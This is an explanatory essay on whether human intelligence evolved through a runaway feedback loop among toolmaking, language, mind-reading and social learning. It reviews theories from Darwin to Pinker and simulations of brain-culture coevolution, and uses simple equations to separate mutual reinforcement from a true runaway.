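# Did Human Intelligence Evolve in a Runaway Process of Mutually Reinforcing Abilities?

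## What a runaway between mental abilities would be

Several theories of human evolution hold that the mental abilities that distinguish people from other apes evolved together, each making the others more advantageous. The usual candidates are tool use, language, reading other minds and learning by watching. In the strongest version, an increase in one ability favoured an increase in another, which in turn favoured more of the first, and growth continued without any further pressure from climate, food or predators. Biologists call such a process a runaway. The geneticist Ronald Fisher developed the idea in 1930 for selection through mate choice, and later authors applied it to intelligence.

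Darwin suggested that tools and intelligence raised each other in *The Descent of Man* (1871), before the term "runaway" was applied to such a process. He imagined an unusually clever member of a tribe inventing a new snare or weapon, which the others copy out of self-interest. The tribe prospers, grows and displaces its neighbours. A larger tribe has a better chance of producing more inventive people, some of whom leave children as clever as themselves. Darwin also thought that tools improved minds directly, because practising each new art "must likewise in some slight degree strengthen the intellect". He believed that habits kept up over many generations could pass to offspring. Biologists have since abandoned that mechanism, but his argument about larger tribes does not depend on it.

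Darwin also included the body in this process. In *The Descent of Man*, he argued that upright posture was an advantage because it freed the hands to use stones and clubs. He thought language and thought reinforced each other too. According to a summary by the Darwin Correspondence Project, which publishes his letters, speech requires a certain mental capacity, and its use then stimulates the brain by making long trains of thought possible.

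### The order of events

Darwin had hardly any fossils of hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. Fossils found since then let researchers estimate brain size from endocranial volume, the volume inside the skull. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, put it at about 400–500 cm³ in the australopiths, small-brained hominins of Africa that walked upright, and at 1,300–1,500 cm³ in Neanderthals and early modern humans of the late Pleistocene, the epoch that ended with the last ice age. Nearly all of that increase happened in the past two million years.

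The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old. Archaeologists usually date the start of the Oldowan tradition, simple flakes struck from cobbles, to about 2.6 million years ago, and the start of the Acheulean, with its shaped handaxes, to about 1.75 million. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, cite work at Olorgesailie in Kenya that places the change from the Acheulean to the Middle Stone Age between 400,000 and 320,000 years ago. The Upper Palaeolithic, known for its blades and symbolic objects, followed around 50,000 to 40,000 years ago.

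*Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution* rejects Darwin's account as he gave it, because hominins walked upright for more than two million years before their brains changed much, and used tools at least a million years before their skulls grew. Posture, tools and intelligence therefore did not all arise together, though tools and intelligence may still have formed a loop at some point. The gap between them counts against a loop that was strong from the first tool onwards and worked quickly. A loop that was weak for a long time and grew stronger later, perhaps when teaching or speech began, could also explain the gap.

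### From coevolution to runaway

Two traits coevolve when change in each affects selection on the other. The effect can be strong or weak, and it can favor the other trait or work against it. For example, a good memory might make speech more valuable by giving people more to talk about, while speech might make a good memory less valuable because a forgetful person can ask somebody. The two abilities would then coevolve, even though speech would hold memory back.

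Two traits are mutually reinforcing when having more of either raises the advantage of having more of the other. A runaway is a special case in which the reinforcement is strong enough for growth to sustain itself until a drawback or limit stops it. Whether reinforcement becomes a runaway depends on the gain. When an increase in one trait leads to an increase in the other, which then leads to a further increase in the first, the gain is the size of that further increase as a share of the initial one.

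A small example makes the difference exact. Let x and y be the levels of two abilities, changing over time like this:

dx/dt = r + a·y − x

dy/dt = r + b·x − y

Here r is a steady outside influence, such as a new diet that favors both abilities. The number a measures how strongly y promotes x, and b how strongly x promotes y. The subtracted x and y represent the burden of maintaining each ability, which grows with the ability itself. The system is in equilibrium when both rates are zero, so x = r + a·y and y = r + b·x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = r(1 + a)/(1 − ab).

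The gain is the product ab. If x rises by one unit, y ends up b units higher, which raises x by a further ab. That increase leads to another of (ab)², and so on. The sum 1 + ab + (ab)² + … stays finite when ab is below one. When a and b are both positive and their product is above one, each increase in x is larger than the one before.

| a | b | Gain (ab) | Level of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.81 | settles at about 1.05r |
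| 0 | 0 | 0 | settles at r |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | settles at 2r |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | settles at 15r |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | settles at 10r |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | grows without limit |

In the row with opposite signs, the abilities coevolve without reinforcing each other. Abilities reinforce each other in every row with two positive numbers, but they run away only in the last of those rows. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the final level by five, so abilities can raise each other a great deal and still level off.

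In the row with a = 2, one link is very strong, but the loop still settles because the link back is weak. Runaway depends on the product of the two links, so proof that language greatly raised the value of toolmaking would not establish whether there was a runaway. We would also need to know how much toolmaking raised the value of language.

Early growth is also a poor guide. If both abilities start at zero, then after one unit of time x has reached 0.95r when a and b are 0.9, and 1.05r when they are 1.1, a difference too small for any fossil series to resolve. After thirty units, x is 9.5r in the first case and 191r in the second. The two cases differ in the shape of the curve over a long stretch, with growth slowing when a and b are 0.9 and speeding up when they are 1.1.

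No real ability grows forever, so something outside the equations has to stop the growth in the last row. For brains, the well-known candidates that Markov and Markov list are the energy that neural tissue burns, the load on the neck and the difficulty of giving birth to large-headed babies. Suppose such burdens rise with the square of the ability, so that 0.01x²/r is subtracted from the growth of x, and likewise for y. The runaway pair then levels off at about 16r, in the same region as pairs that never ran away. A large final brain could therefore have evolved with or without a runaway.

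Ben-Dor and Barkai argue that if a bigger brain confers a fixed benefit while its disadvantages grow with size, selection will keep brain size at an optimum. Their example of a loop that settles comes from a theory of human childhood, in which skilled foraging allows a longer period of growing up, which in turn allows greater skill. In Kaplan and Robson's formal version, the two still converge on the best division of effort between growing, learning and reproducing, and stay there unless the rewards of skill keep shifting.

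Some authors use "runaway" more loosely. Ben‐Dor and Barkai use it for a feedback loop with positive gain, and *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution* applies it both to arms races within a species and to any two traits whose changes reinforce each other across generations. Under either definition, the pair with a = b = 0.5 counts as a runaway, even though it settles at 2r. Much of the evidence that authors offer for "runaway" is evidence for mutual reinforcement as defined here, and the claim that the gain exceeded one needs separate support.

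Even a feedback loop with a gain above one can run in either direction. Ben‐Dor and Barkai note that in Fisher's model, the starting conditions determine which way the trait goes. A theory of intelligence must also explain why the loop ran towards more ability.

### Four loops under one name

At least four different loops appear in this literature, and they differ in what x and y are.

Darwin's remarks on speech and thought describe a loop between two abilities in the same mind. *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction* describes a larger loop, in which new capacities for tools and language let people remake their habitats, while brain expansion supplied the tissue for those capacities. The paper suggests that hominin evolution seems remarkably rapid for a response to outside change alone, and that such interactions may have sped it up.

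In a loop between brains and culture, only one part is inside the head. The other is the stock of skills that a group holds. Markov and Markov argue that better social learning, meaning learning from others, lets more inventions survive as traditions. A richer stock of traditions gives each learner more to gain, which favours still better learning. They add two side loops, in which culture may lengthen life, giving the old more time to teach, and may improve nutrition, easing the limit on brain growth. None of this requires one mental ability to help another. In most runs of their simulation, the only gene that can evolve is the one for memory capacity.

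Competition between people forms a loop when the value of being clever depends on how clever one's rivals are. Here x and y can be the same ability in different people. The zoologist Richard Alexander based his account of human origins on this kind of competition, arguing that hominins became "their own principal hostile force of nature" as predators and other species came to matter less. *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution* extends the argument. Working out how to handle each of 50 to 150 acquaintances, and how each would respond, is a problem that can keep getting harder, so the paper predicts that competition over it will escalate almost without limit. It accepts that the demands of neural tissue may cap brain size, and argues that the unlimited escalation is in how brains are organised, which fossils can do little to confirm or refute. Choice of mates and allies can form a similar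 loop, in which displays of wit and a preference for wit escalate together.

In the remaining loop, which Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd proposed in 2016, parents' intelligence and infants' helplessness increase each other. Babies with large brains have to be born early in their development, which leaves them helpless for longer. Keeping them alive takes intelligent parents, whose children inherit larger brains. This loop doesn't require rivals or a stock of traditions.

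All four could have operated, at different times or together, but each needs its own evidence. Proving that hominins grew cleverer by outwitting each other would not show whether language made them better toolmakers. A simulation in which culture and memory grow rapidly together would not show anything about infants.

Ben-Dor and Barkai sort loops by their carrier, which holds the effect of one generation's activity until the next generation encounters it. They doubt that a loop carried inside bodies could pose a steadily growing problem for two million years. They propose a loop with its carrier outside the body, in which hunters depleted the large animals and the smaller prey that remained demanded more skill. They are defending their own theory here, and the two-ability equations do allow an internal loop with a gain above one. But they are right that every such theory, including each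 of the four, should explain where the energy for the extra brain came from.

### What different kinds of evidence could show

A mathematical model can show whether a loop is possible by calculating whether the gain exceeds one under assumed benefits, drawbacks and rates of learning. It does not test whether hominins ever met those conditions.

Fossils show how fast the brain grew. Markov and Markov go further and argue that two million years of growth in an organ that uses so much energy "almost inevitably" imply positive feedback. But a tripling over two million years, at 25 years per generation, averages about 0.0014% per generation, and a weak, steady outside pressure could produce that rate. It is harder to explain why the growth kept going in the same direction for so long. Ben‐Dor and Barkai emphasize this persistence, but they accept that a continuous outside trend could in principle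 explain it as well as a feedback loop could. They also warn against circular reasoning. Researchers who estimate an extinct species' group size from its brain proportions cannot then use that estimate as evidence that group size drove the brain's evolution.

Markov and Markov cite studies in which larger-brained primates rely more on social learning, live longer and form larger groups. These comparisons between living species show that the traits are associated, but one would expect the same association whether the gain were 0.25 or 1.21. It could also arise without a loop, if a richer diet supported both bigger brains and bigger groups.

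Psychologists can test whether improving one ability improves another by training children in the first and measuring the second. This comes closer than any other method to measuring a or b. But the children already have modern brains, and the effect appears within a single lifetime. Evolutionary reinforcement depends on whether people with more of one ability left more descendants when they also had more of the other, which no training study can observe.

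## Arguments that tool use, social reasoning and language drove one another

In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) gave one of the fullest verbal arguments that mental abilities drove one another's evolution. He was answering Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin but came to doubt that it could explain the human mind. Wallace thought that foragers had no use for a brain nearly as good as a philosopher's. Pinker replied that foraging takes a great deal of thought.

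He starts from an idea that John Tooby and Irven DeVore published in 1987. Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that has evolved speed, armour or poison to protect itself. Other animals overcome these defences by evolving better bodies over many generations, but people can devise a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime, far faster than the prey can evolve a response.

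Pinker illustrates this with an anthropologist's description of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon looking for armadillos. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by the insects at its mouth, filled it with smoke from burning termite nests and blocked the other exits where smoke came out. Once, after they had dug several holes without success, a man pushed a knotted vine into the tunnel and twirled it so that the others could hear where the knot was. They dug there and found the animal. The hunt required knowledge of animals and materials, teamwork, and speech to coordinate the work.

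### Know-how, language and cooperation

Pinker argues that know-how, language and cooperation between non-relatives each made the other two more valuable. Language made know-how more valuable because people could learn in minutes what had taken somebody else years of trial and error, and could pass it on to children and friends. Cooperation made language more valuable because nobody gains by giving useful information to an enemy.

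Cooperation, in turn, was more useful to people who had know-how to exchange. Someone who teaches fishing keeps the skill, unlike someone who gives away a fish. Teaching also takes little effort, and the pupil may benefit for life. Biologists expect unrelated individuals to evolve to trade favours when helping takes little from the giver and greatly benefits the receiver, and sharing information fits that condition unusually well. Language also lets people bargain over favours that they will return much later.

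This argument depends almost entirely on language. Pinker says less about how know-how and cooperation could have reinforced each other before hominins spoke, beyond noting that groups let skills spread and reward the social intelligence that protects cooperators from cheats. One ability may also hinder another. Once everyone in a band knows a fishing method, nobody needs to get it from the inventor, and the fish may run short. Copying therefore makes it easier to learn from others but can make inventing less rewarding. Pinker includes the easier learning in his argument but does not weigh it against the reduced reward for inventing.

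As evidence for the loop, Pinker points out that all three abilities are far more developed in humans than in other species, which he thinks can hardly be a coincidence. But a single cause that raised all three would produce the same pattern, and it would be circular to infer the loop from the pattern and then use the loop to explain the pattern. Pinker also argues that the abilities are beneficial because modern science, organisations and media, which are reasoning, cooperation and language on a large scale, plainly work. This is evidence that large amounts of each ability are useful. The theory also needs the first small increases to have been useful, and a slightly better grammar may be of little use to a speaker whose listeners lack it.

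Pinker describes selection pressures that reinforced each other, and expects the abilities to have grown gradually before "exploding" in modern humans. He does not claim a runaway in which each increase led to a larger one, and his argument does not establish how strongly the abilities affected one another.

Stout and Hecht (2017) raise a difficulty for Pinker's theory and for theories built on social learning. Both kinds of theory imply that even small initial gains set off powerful feedback, which makes it hard to explain why only humans evolved this way. Pinker's answer is that hominins had a rare combination of traits: grasping hands freed by upright walking, group living, and a diet that included some meat, which is nourishing and takes more intelligence to get than leaves. Chimpanzees also have grasping hands, live in groups and eat some meat, so upright walking has to explain much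 of the difference, but it evolved long before the brain grew larger.

### Wider versions of the loop

In 2012 Andrew Whiten and David Erdal proposed a "socio-cognitive niche". They thought intelligence and technology alone could not explain how a medium-sized ape came to compete with specialised carnivores for large prey. Their niche has five parts: cooperation, egalitarianism, language, cultural transmission and mind-reading (working out what others believe, want or intend).

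The added parts bring new links. Hunters who can tell what their companions intend can divide up a task more easily, so mind-reading makes cooperation more productive. Equality also makes cooperation more productive, because others have no reason to help catch the meat if a dominant individual will seize it. But five parts allow twenty one-way links, and good arguments for a handful of them do not establish the others.

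In *The Evolved Apprentice* (2012), the philosopher Kim Sterelny argued that the surroundings in which children learn also played a part. A child who grows up among toolmakers has suitable stone and discarded flakes to hand, can watch adults at work, and can practise with occasional help. Adults create most of these conditions by doing their own work, so skills could pass fairly reliably between generations before anyone had language or taught deliberately. As adults become more skilled, children have better conditions for learning, and the extra food the adults bring home supports a longer childhood.

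Sterelny's account helps explain the period before speech, where Pinker's is weakest. Pinker cites figures that fit a long apprenticeship. Among hunter-gatherers, men produce less food than they eat until they are 18, and their output peaks at 32. The late peak suggests that hunting takes years to learn, but it does not establish that the need to learn hunting made brains larger.

A short version of the loop has since appeared in general surveys. In *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022) credit the anthropologist Joseph Henrich with the view that toolmaking created selection for social tolerance, attention, working memory, social learning and language, which then allowed more invention and larger-scale cooperation. Their summary does not estimate the strength of any of these links.

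### Toolmaking and language

Other proposals concern only two abilities, so the links between them are easier to examine. In 1991 the psychologist Patricia Greenfield suggested that toolmaking and language had a common origin. Young children learn to nest cups and to combine words into phrases over the same period. She proposed that a single brain region, Broca's area, handles both before its circuits specialise.

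The archaeologist Dietrich Stout has developed the connection by studying stone toolmaking. Making a handaxe involves goals within goals. To thin an edge, the toolmaker must remove a particular flake, and to remove that flake, they must first prepare the surface the hammer will strike. Stout also argues that such skills are hard to learn just by watching, so toolmakers would have benefited from teaching and deliberate communication.

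Shared circuits and teaching are two different mechanisms. If toolmaking and syntax use the same circuits, an improvement in those circuits helps both at once, and a and b could both be zero. The teaching argument does link toolmaking to language, but only in that direction. For the two to reinforce each other, language must also have made toolmaking more valuable, perhaps by letting people explain steps that a learner cannot see. Experiments on toolmaking and syntax in living people can test for shared circuits more directly than they can test for selection.

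The neuroscientist Michael Arbib's theory also begins with the hands. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Computational Tool for Language Evolution Research* (2020), he proposes that the brain systems for handling objects and for watching others handle them let hominins recognise each other's intentions and provided the basis for syntax. In this account, action influenced language, with no influence in the other direction.

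### Language and mind-reading

Woensdregt, Cummins and Smith (2020) used a simulation to test whether language and mind-reading could in principle reinforce each other. In *A computational model of the cultural co-evolution of language and mindreading*, they created populations of 100 agents that talk about three objects using three signals. Each agent has a lexicon, which links signals to objects, and a perspective, which affects the object it is likely to mention in a given situation. Agents cannot directly observe each other's lexicons or perspectives.

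A learner hears 120 utterances from one member of the previous generation and has to infer both the speaker's lexicon and the speaker's perspective. The learner can start without knowing any words, because speakers with different perspectives mention things in different proportions as the situation changes. A rough estimate of the speaker's perspective then helps the learner work out what the words mean, which in turn improves the estimate. Learning fails if every signal can mean every object.

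The populations began with exactly that useless lexicon. Of the 343 possible lexicons, 6 are perfectly clear, 7 are useless and 330 lie in between. The simulation ran for 400 generations under three conditions:

- When every agent was equally likely to have learners, the mix of lexicons stayed close to what random choice would produce. Agents with a strong initial bias towards thinking that others shared their perspective did barely better than chance at communicating or at inferring perspectives.
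- When better communicators had more learners, clear lexicons took over, and agents also became better at inferring perspectives.
- When better perspective-takers had more learners, lexicons became clearer as well, but perfectly clear ones became the majority only among the biased agents, who needed more help from words.

The agents' inborn learning ability never changed, so all the improvement in mind-reading came from better language. Woensdregt and colleagues assumed, based on studies of children, that language and mind-reading help each other, so the model's results cannot be evidence that they do. The first condition is the most informative, because a loop with a gain above one should have enlarged the small improvements that arise by chance, and this one did not. It strengthened an outside pressure, which the researchers suggest came from a growing need to forage together.

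Woensdregt and colleagues also describe an earlier simulation, by Tao Gong and Lan Shuai (2012), in which genes for joint attention could evolve. Informative lexicons appeared only if agents started with a high level of joint attention or if selection favoured successful communication. Woensdregt and colleagues took this as support for the view that mind-reading had to improve before language could start. The order in which the two develop in such models thus depends partly on what the modellers allow to evolve.

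### Learning and the information it works on

Lotem, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of cognitive mechanisms in response to cultural innovations*, look for a feedback loop in the mechanisms of learning. They ask whether language and toolmaking changed these mechanisms, much as dairy farming favoured genes for digesting milk in adulthood. In their theory, the mechanisms that collect information evolve together with those that store and connect it.

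Memory for speech illustrates the idea. Suppose a child keeps a sequence of sounds only if the child hears it again before forgetting it. If memories fade too slowly, the child keeps many sequences that recurred by chance, and if they fade too quickly, the child forgets real words before hearing them again. The best rate of forgetting depends on how often useful patterns recur in what the child hears, so a change in how people talk would change which rate natural selection favours.

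The theory was at first only verbal, but *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning* reports that later simulations produced a gradual path from simple association, through chains of associations, to networks that group items into hierarchies. The last version reproduced a range of findings about human language. These results make evolution by small steps credible, but the link from culture to learning is better supported. Neuroscience News' *Cultural Activities May Influence the Way We Think* quotes the researchers' conclusion that it is "more parsimonious and more productive" to assume that culture shaped cognition than to assume the opposite. That conclusion is a reason to adopt a working assumption, not a measurement of the strength of any feedback loop.

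### Thoughts that set off other thoughts

Gabora and Steel (2017), in *Autocatalytic networks in cognition and the origin of culture*, borrow their mathematics from research on the origin of life. A set of chemical reactions is autocatalytic if the set, together with a basic supply of "food" molecules, provides every ingredient and catalyst its reactions need. In their model, memories and ideas take the place of molecules, a reaction occurs when one thought leads to another, and the catalyst is whatever prompts the change. For example, if a person thinking about a dog forms a new opinion of it by imagining what her mother would think, the mother's imagined view is the catalyst.

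The model contrasts two kinds of mind, following the psychologist Merlin Donald. In the "episodic" mind, which Gabora and Steel attribute to *Homo habilis*, only events in the outside world prompt new thoughts. In the "mimetic" mind of *Homo erectus*, thoughts can also prompt each other. Whether a stream of thought continues depends on how quickly thoughts prompt others compared with how quickly they drop out of working memory. If each thought prompts an average of 0.5 others before it fades, a stream contains two thoughts on average, by the same calculation as for the gain. If each prompts 0.9, it contains ten. If each prompts more than one, the stream can continue indefinitely. The positive feedback arises because streams also leave new memories, which prompt further thoughts.

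This is a real threshold, but the loop runs within one person's lifetime. Gabora and Steel take the larger brain of *Homo erectus* as given and assume that it stored memories in more detail, so that memories overlapped more and were more likely to trigger one another. They also assume that this tendency settled at a level high enough to connect ideas, but not so high that every memory triggered every other. Their model includes no way for better thinking to favour a bigger brain. They call the model general and schematic, and they do not estimate its quantities from data.

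The comparison with chemistry also shows less than it seems to. Their proof counts all past stimuli as food and defines the self-sustaining, or autocatalytic, set as all the mental steps that have taken place. Any mind in which such steps have begun, including the episodic mind, therefore contains an autocatalytic set. The two minds differ only in the length and frequency of their streams of thought.

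An earlier simulation has a similar weakness. In *An Agent-based Model of the Cognitive Mechanisms*, Gabora and Saberi (2011) found that agents able to chain movements together kept inventing better actions, while agents limited to single steps eventually stopped improving. But the scoring rule added a point for every extra step, so it set no upper limit on the scores of agents that could chain movements.

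### Accounts that need no loop

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick trace language to a single change. They hold that its core is an operation called merge, which joins two elements into a unit that can be joined to others. According to *Introduction: Aims and Assumptions*, they think merge first served thought and people later used it for communication. Because merge is so simple, they see no need for a gradual history in which language and other abilities strengthened each other.

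The archaeologist Richard Klein argued that a genetic change about 50,000 years ago made fully modern behaviour possible, probably by improving language. *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013) describes such a late biological advance as the dominant view of its time, but also gives the main evidence against it. Blades, bone tools, long-distance trade and art appear in Africa tens of thousands of years before the supposed revolution in Europe. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that modern behaviour built up gradually from as early as 250,000 to 300,000 years ago.

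A late change could explain syntax or art, but not brain growth that had already happened. Berwick and Chomsky also assume that our ancestors already had the concepts that merge combines and much of the memory and speech that make it useful. A feedback loop could have produced those earlier abilities even if merge appeared in a single step.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that the process began with a social motive. In his account, hominins who depended on each other for food came to share goals and attention in a way that other apes do not, and language, teaching and complex culture followed. *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming* similarly claims that language and mind-reading transform abilities people share with other apes, including causal understanding and tool use. If the influence went only from social abilities and language to the others, there was no feedback loop. But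 *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Computational Tool for Language Evolution Research* describes a version of Tomasello's theory in which collaboration and communication developed together under the same pressure, and a process that began with a social motive could still have involved feedback later.

In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes questions whether these abilities arose mainly through genetic change. She argues that imitation, mind-reading and language are "gadgets" that each child builds from general learning abilities and information from other people, and that cultural evolution improved them much as it improved tools. On this view, the abilities could have developed together without advances in one leading to selection for genes that improved another.

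Heyes's theory still allows for a feedback loop. According to *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations*, she thinks small changes to ape-like minds started a process that grew as hominins relied more on social learning and group effort. The simulation by Woensdregt and colleagues is an example of mutual reinforcement that needs no genetic change.

Those researchers also cite a twin study in which differences in environment explained most of the variation in children's mind-reading. This fits Heyes's view, but it is weak evidence about the ability's origins, because differences between children can come mostly from upbringing even if they all inherit the same genetic basis for it. The evidence for inherited adaptations to culture also has a gap. *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?* argues that most of the research cited for them shows that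 people readily copy others, without directly testing whether selection shaped the mechanisms for copying.

The philosopher Richard Moore proposes a one-way link from language to mind-reading in *The cultural evolution of mind-modelling*. He argues that people invented the vocabulary of beliefs and desires and refined it over generations, and that learning a language does not require the uniquely human kind of mind-reading. Tomasello puts mind-reading before language. Both could be right if simple intention-reading helped language begin and language later made it possible to reason about false beliefs. That would be a sequence from intention-reading to language to false-belief reasoning, which looks like a loop only if the first and last steps are both called "mind-reading".

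### Telling a loop from a single cause

The two-ability equations show precisely how a loop differs from a single cause. Here x is mind-reading and y is language. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, mind-reading promotes language, but language does not promote mind-reading. With both at 0.5, each ability promotes the other, forming a loop with a gain of 0.25. The table gives the eventual change in each ability when an outside influence adds one unit to one of them.

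| Arrangement | Outside influence raises mind-reading | Outside influence raises language |
|---|---|---|
| Loop (a = b = 0.5) | mind-reading +1.33, language +0.67 | mind-reading +0.67, language +1.33 |
| Mind-reading drives language (a = 0, b = 0.5) | mind-reading +1, language +0.5 | mind-reading 0, language +1 |
| No link (a = b = 0) | mind-reading +1, language 0 | mind-reading 0, language +1 |

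If mind-reading improves first, language follows whether the two abilities reinforce each other in a loop or mind-reading only drives language. The size of the change in language differs between the two cases, but nobody knows its size in extinct hominins. If language improves first, mind-reading responds only in the loop. A change that begins in the supposed effect and spreads back to the supposed cause would therefore be evidence of a loop. For Tomasello's theory, this would mean evidence that better language or tools brought further selection for cooperation. For Berwick and Chomsky's, it would mean evidence that language kept evolving because technology had changed.

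Pinker proposed a genetic test, predicting that many genes with particular effects on intelligence, language or social behaviour would show signs of selection in the human lineage. He gave FOXP2, which causes speech and grammar problems when mutated, as an early example. A large number of such genes would be evidence against one decisive mutation and against a purely cultural origin. It would not distinguish a loop from a series of one-way effects, since both involve selection on many genes. Knowing when variants of these genes spread would be more useful than knowing how many genes were selected. A one-way account would have trouble explaining why variants that improve language spread first, then variants that improve social reasoning, then more variants that improve language. To establish such an order, geneticists would need to know both how each variant affected the mind and when it spread.

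## Simulations in which brains and culture grow together

The verbal arguments don't establish how strong each link is. Three teams have quantified the loop between brains and culture, in which a larger stock of skills favours bigger brains, and these brains preserve more skills.

Biologists call this idea the cultural drive hypothesis. The term comes from the biochemist Allan Wilson, who thought that clever animals speed up their own evolution by inventing new habits and copying them from each other, which exposes them to new selection pressures. The biologist Kevin Laland and others later argued that the process could keep itself going.

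### Tricks for winning mates

*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) tests the hypothesis that intelligence evolved to outwit companions through deception, manipulation and alliances. In its simulation, males invent such strategies, copy them from each other and use them to compete for mates.

Each individual inherits two traits. Learning ability, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly a male picks up a trick. Capacity determines how many tricks he can hold, up to a maximum that the researchers set at 16, 32 or 64. Both traits need brain tissue, so both lower a child's chance of surviving to adulthood:

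survival = e^(−½[(L/2)² + (C/2)²])

Here L is learning ability and C is capacity as a share of the maximum. A child with neither trait always survives, and a child with both at their maximum survives 78% of the time.

More valuable tricks tend to be more complex, and complex tricks take longer to learn. A male almost stops learning once his memory is full. Under the default settings, a male who knows four more average tricks than his rival wins about 73% of their contests. If he wins that often against everyone, he fathers about three and a half times as many children as a male who wins half his contests.

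The simulations started with populations of 50 to 150 individuals who had no learning ability, capacity or tricks. Almost nothing changed for thousands of generations, which Gavrilets and Vose call the dormant phase. Males occasionally invented a trick, but nobody else could learn it. A mutation that gave someone capacity without learning ability, or the reverse, slightly lowered survival and brought no benefit. The phase ended when mutations for one trait happened to persist until mutations for the other appeared, and individuals with both survived long enough to learn something useful. With realistic settings, this took about 5,000 to 25,000 generations, or 125,000 to 625,000 years at 25 years per generation. The wait was shorter in larger populations and when more genes affected each trait, since both increase the supply of mutations.

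A "cognitive explosion" followed. Every increase in capacity or learning ability now let males learn more tricks and win more mates, and the growing stock of tricks made further increases worthwhile. Both traits reached substantial levels within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations, and capacity rose faster and further. The tricks became simpler during the explosion. A complex trick helped a male more, but simple ones spread from male to male first.

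Growth then levelled off. In one set of runs with a maximum capacity of 64, average capacity reached 54.5 and average learning ability 0.33. Under the survival equation, about one in ten children with brains like that would die because of them. The researchers attribute the levelling off to these deaths. That is a fair explanation for learning ability, but capacity had also come close to the maximum the program allowed. The equation counts capacity only as a share of that maximum, so room for 64 tricks in a run with a maximum of 64 lowers survival no more than room for 16 in a run with a maximum of 16. The simulation therefore cannot predict where growth in a real brain would have stopped.

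Gavrilets and Vose also varied the reward for winning. When they cut the number of mates available to an unbeaten male from 20 to 5, average capacity fell from 57.0 to 47.5. They suggest that cognitive abilities may decline in modern societies, where social success no longer brings many more children. But cutting the top reward by three quarters lowered capacity by only a sixth, and they warn against applying the model directly to human history.

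They left out competition and learning among females, harmful tricks, and any preference for copying successful males. They expected harmful tricks to delay the explosion and selective copying to speed it up. The model also does not explain why only one lineage went through such an explosion. Males compete for mates in many species, and the only part of the rules that may be specific to hominins is how often mating is possible.

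### Knowledge of every kind

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, replaced tricks with a single quantity, adaptive knowledge, which could be about food, predators, tools or other people. They simulated 50 groups that began with 10 members each and ran for 200,000 generations, roughly the time since the split from chimpanzees. Everyone started with a brain of size 1 and no knowledge, and tended to learn only asocially, meaning by finding things out alone.

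Four inherited traits can evolve: brain size, the tendency to learn socially, the tendency to learn from adults other than the parent, and the ability to pick out the most knowledgeable adults. In each generation, individuals are born, learn once from a parent or on their own, may learn a second time, and have a 10% chance of moving to another group. Then they either die or survive to reproduce.

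A person gains knowledge from asocial learning equal, on average, to a fixed share of their brain size. If the share is 0.5, a brain of size 50 acquires about 25 units of knowledge. In social learning, a person gains a share of what the person they copy knows. This share is called the transmission fidelity, so copying somebody who knows 40 units at a fidelity of 0.9 yields about 36. Nobody can hold more units of knowledge than their brain size.

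Bigger brains raise the risk of dying, and knowledge lowers it. Muthukrishna and colleagues give the death rate as

death rate = (B²/10,000) × e^(−λK/B)

where B is brain size and K is knowledge, so that K/B is how full the brain is. The number λ measures how much knowledge improves survival. They call it the richness of the environment, because in a rich environment a little knowledge gives access to a lot of food.

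| Brain size | Death rate, empty | Death rate, full (λ = 1) | Death rate, full (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

A quarter of individuals with an empty brain of size 50 die before they reproduce, as do all of those with an empty brain of size 100. Under this equation, a bigger brain never improves survival, even when it is full. If two brains are equally full, the risk of death falls by the same proportion for both, so the individual with the bigger brain is still more likely to die. A rich environment lowers the death rate of individuals with large brains, but doesn't make them safer than those with small brains.

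The pressure for bigger brains has to come from births instead. Within a group, people who know more may have more children. Groups with more knowledge can also be larger, since a group can support about 10 members plus 10 for each unit of average knowledge. Larger groups contain more knowledge to copy.

### How narrow the conditions for take-off are

The researchers asked when this process would lead to cumulative culture. They counted a population as having it only if someone with an average brain had less than a 0.1% chance of working out the group's average knowledge alone. Under most settings, populations continued to learn mainly through individual effort rather than from others.

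Transmission fidelity mattered most. If learners copy someone who knows 10% more than the group average, average knowledge grows from one generation to the next only when fidelity is above 1/1.1, or about 91%. Below that, learners lose more knowledge in copying than they gain by choosing a knowledgeable person to copy. In the simulations that began with social learners, large brains and heavy reliance on social learning evolved under a wide range of settings once fidelity passed 85%. When everyone began as an asocial learner, which the researchers consider more realistic, the threshold rose to nearly 100%. They admit that their rules may exaggerate this, because a young social learner who does not later learn from other adults misses the second round of learning.

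Social learning is hard to establish because copying is useless when nobody knows anything. Even in simulations that began with social learners, asocial learners soon took over. Once the asocial learners had built up enough knowledge, social learners could spread again by copying it. Ancestors who were good at asocial learning left more knowledge to copy, so social learners ended up with larger brains. But if asocial learning was too effective, individuals had little reason to copy.

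The environment also had to be rich enough for knowledge to offset the burden of a large brain. Muthukrishna and colleagues speculate that forests first allowed hominins' ancestors to evolve large brains through asocial learning. When the forests thinned into savannah, social learning may then have become a more efficient way to fill those brains with knowledge. They did not simulate this environmental change.

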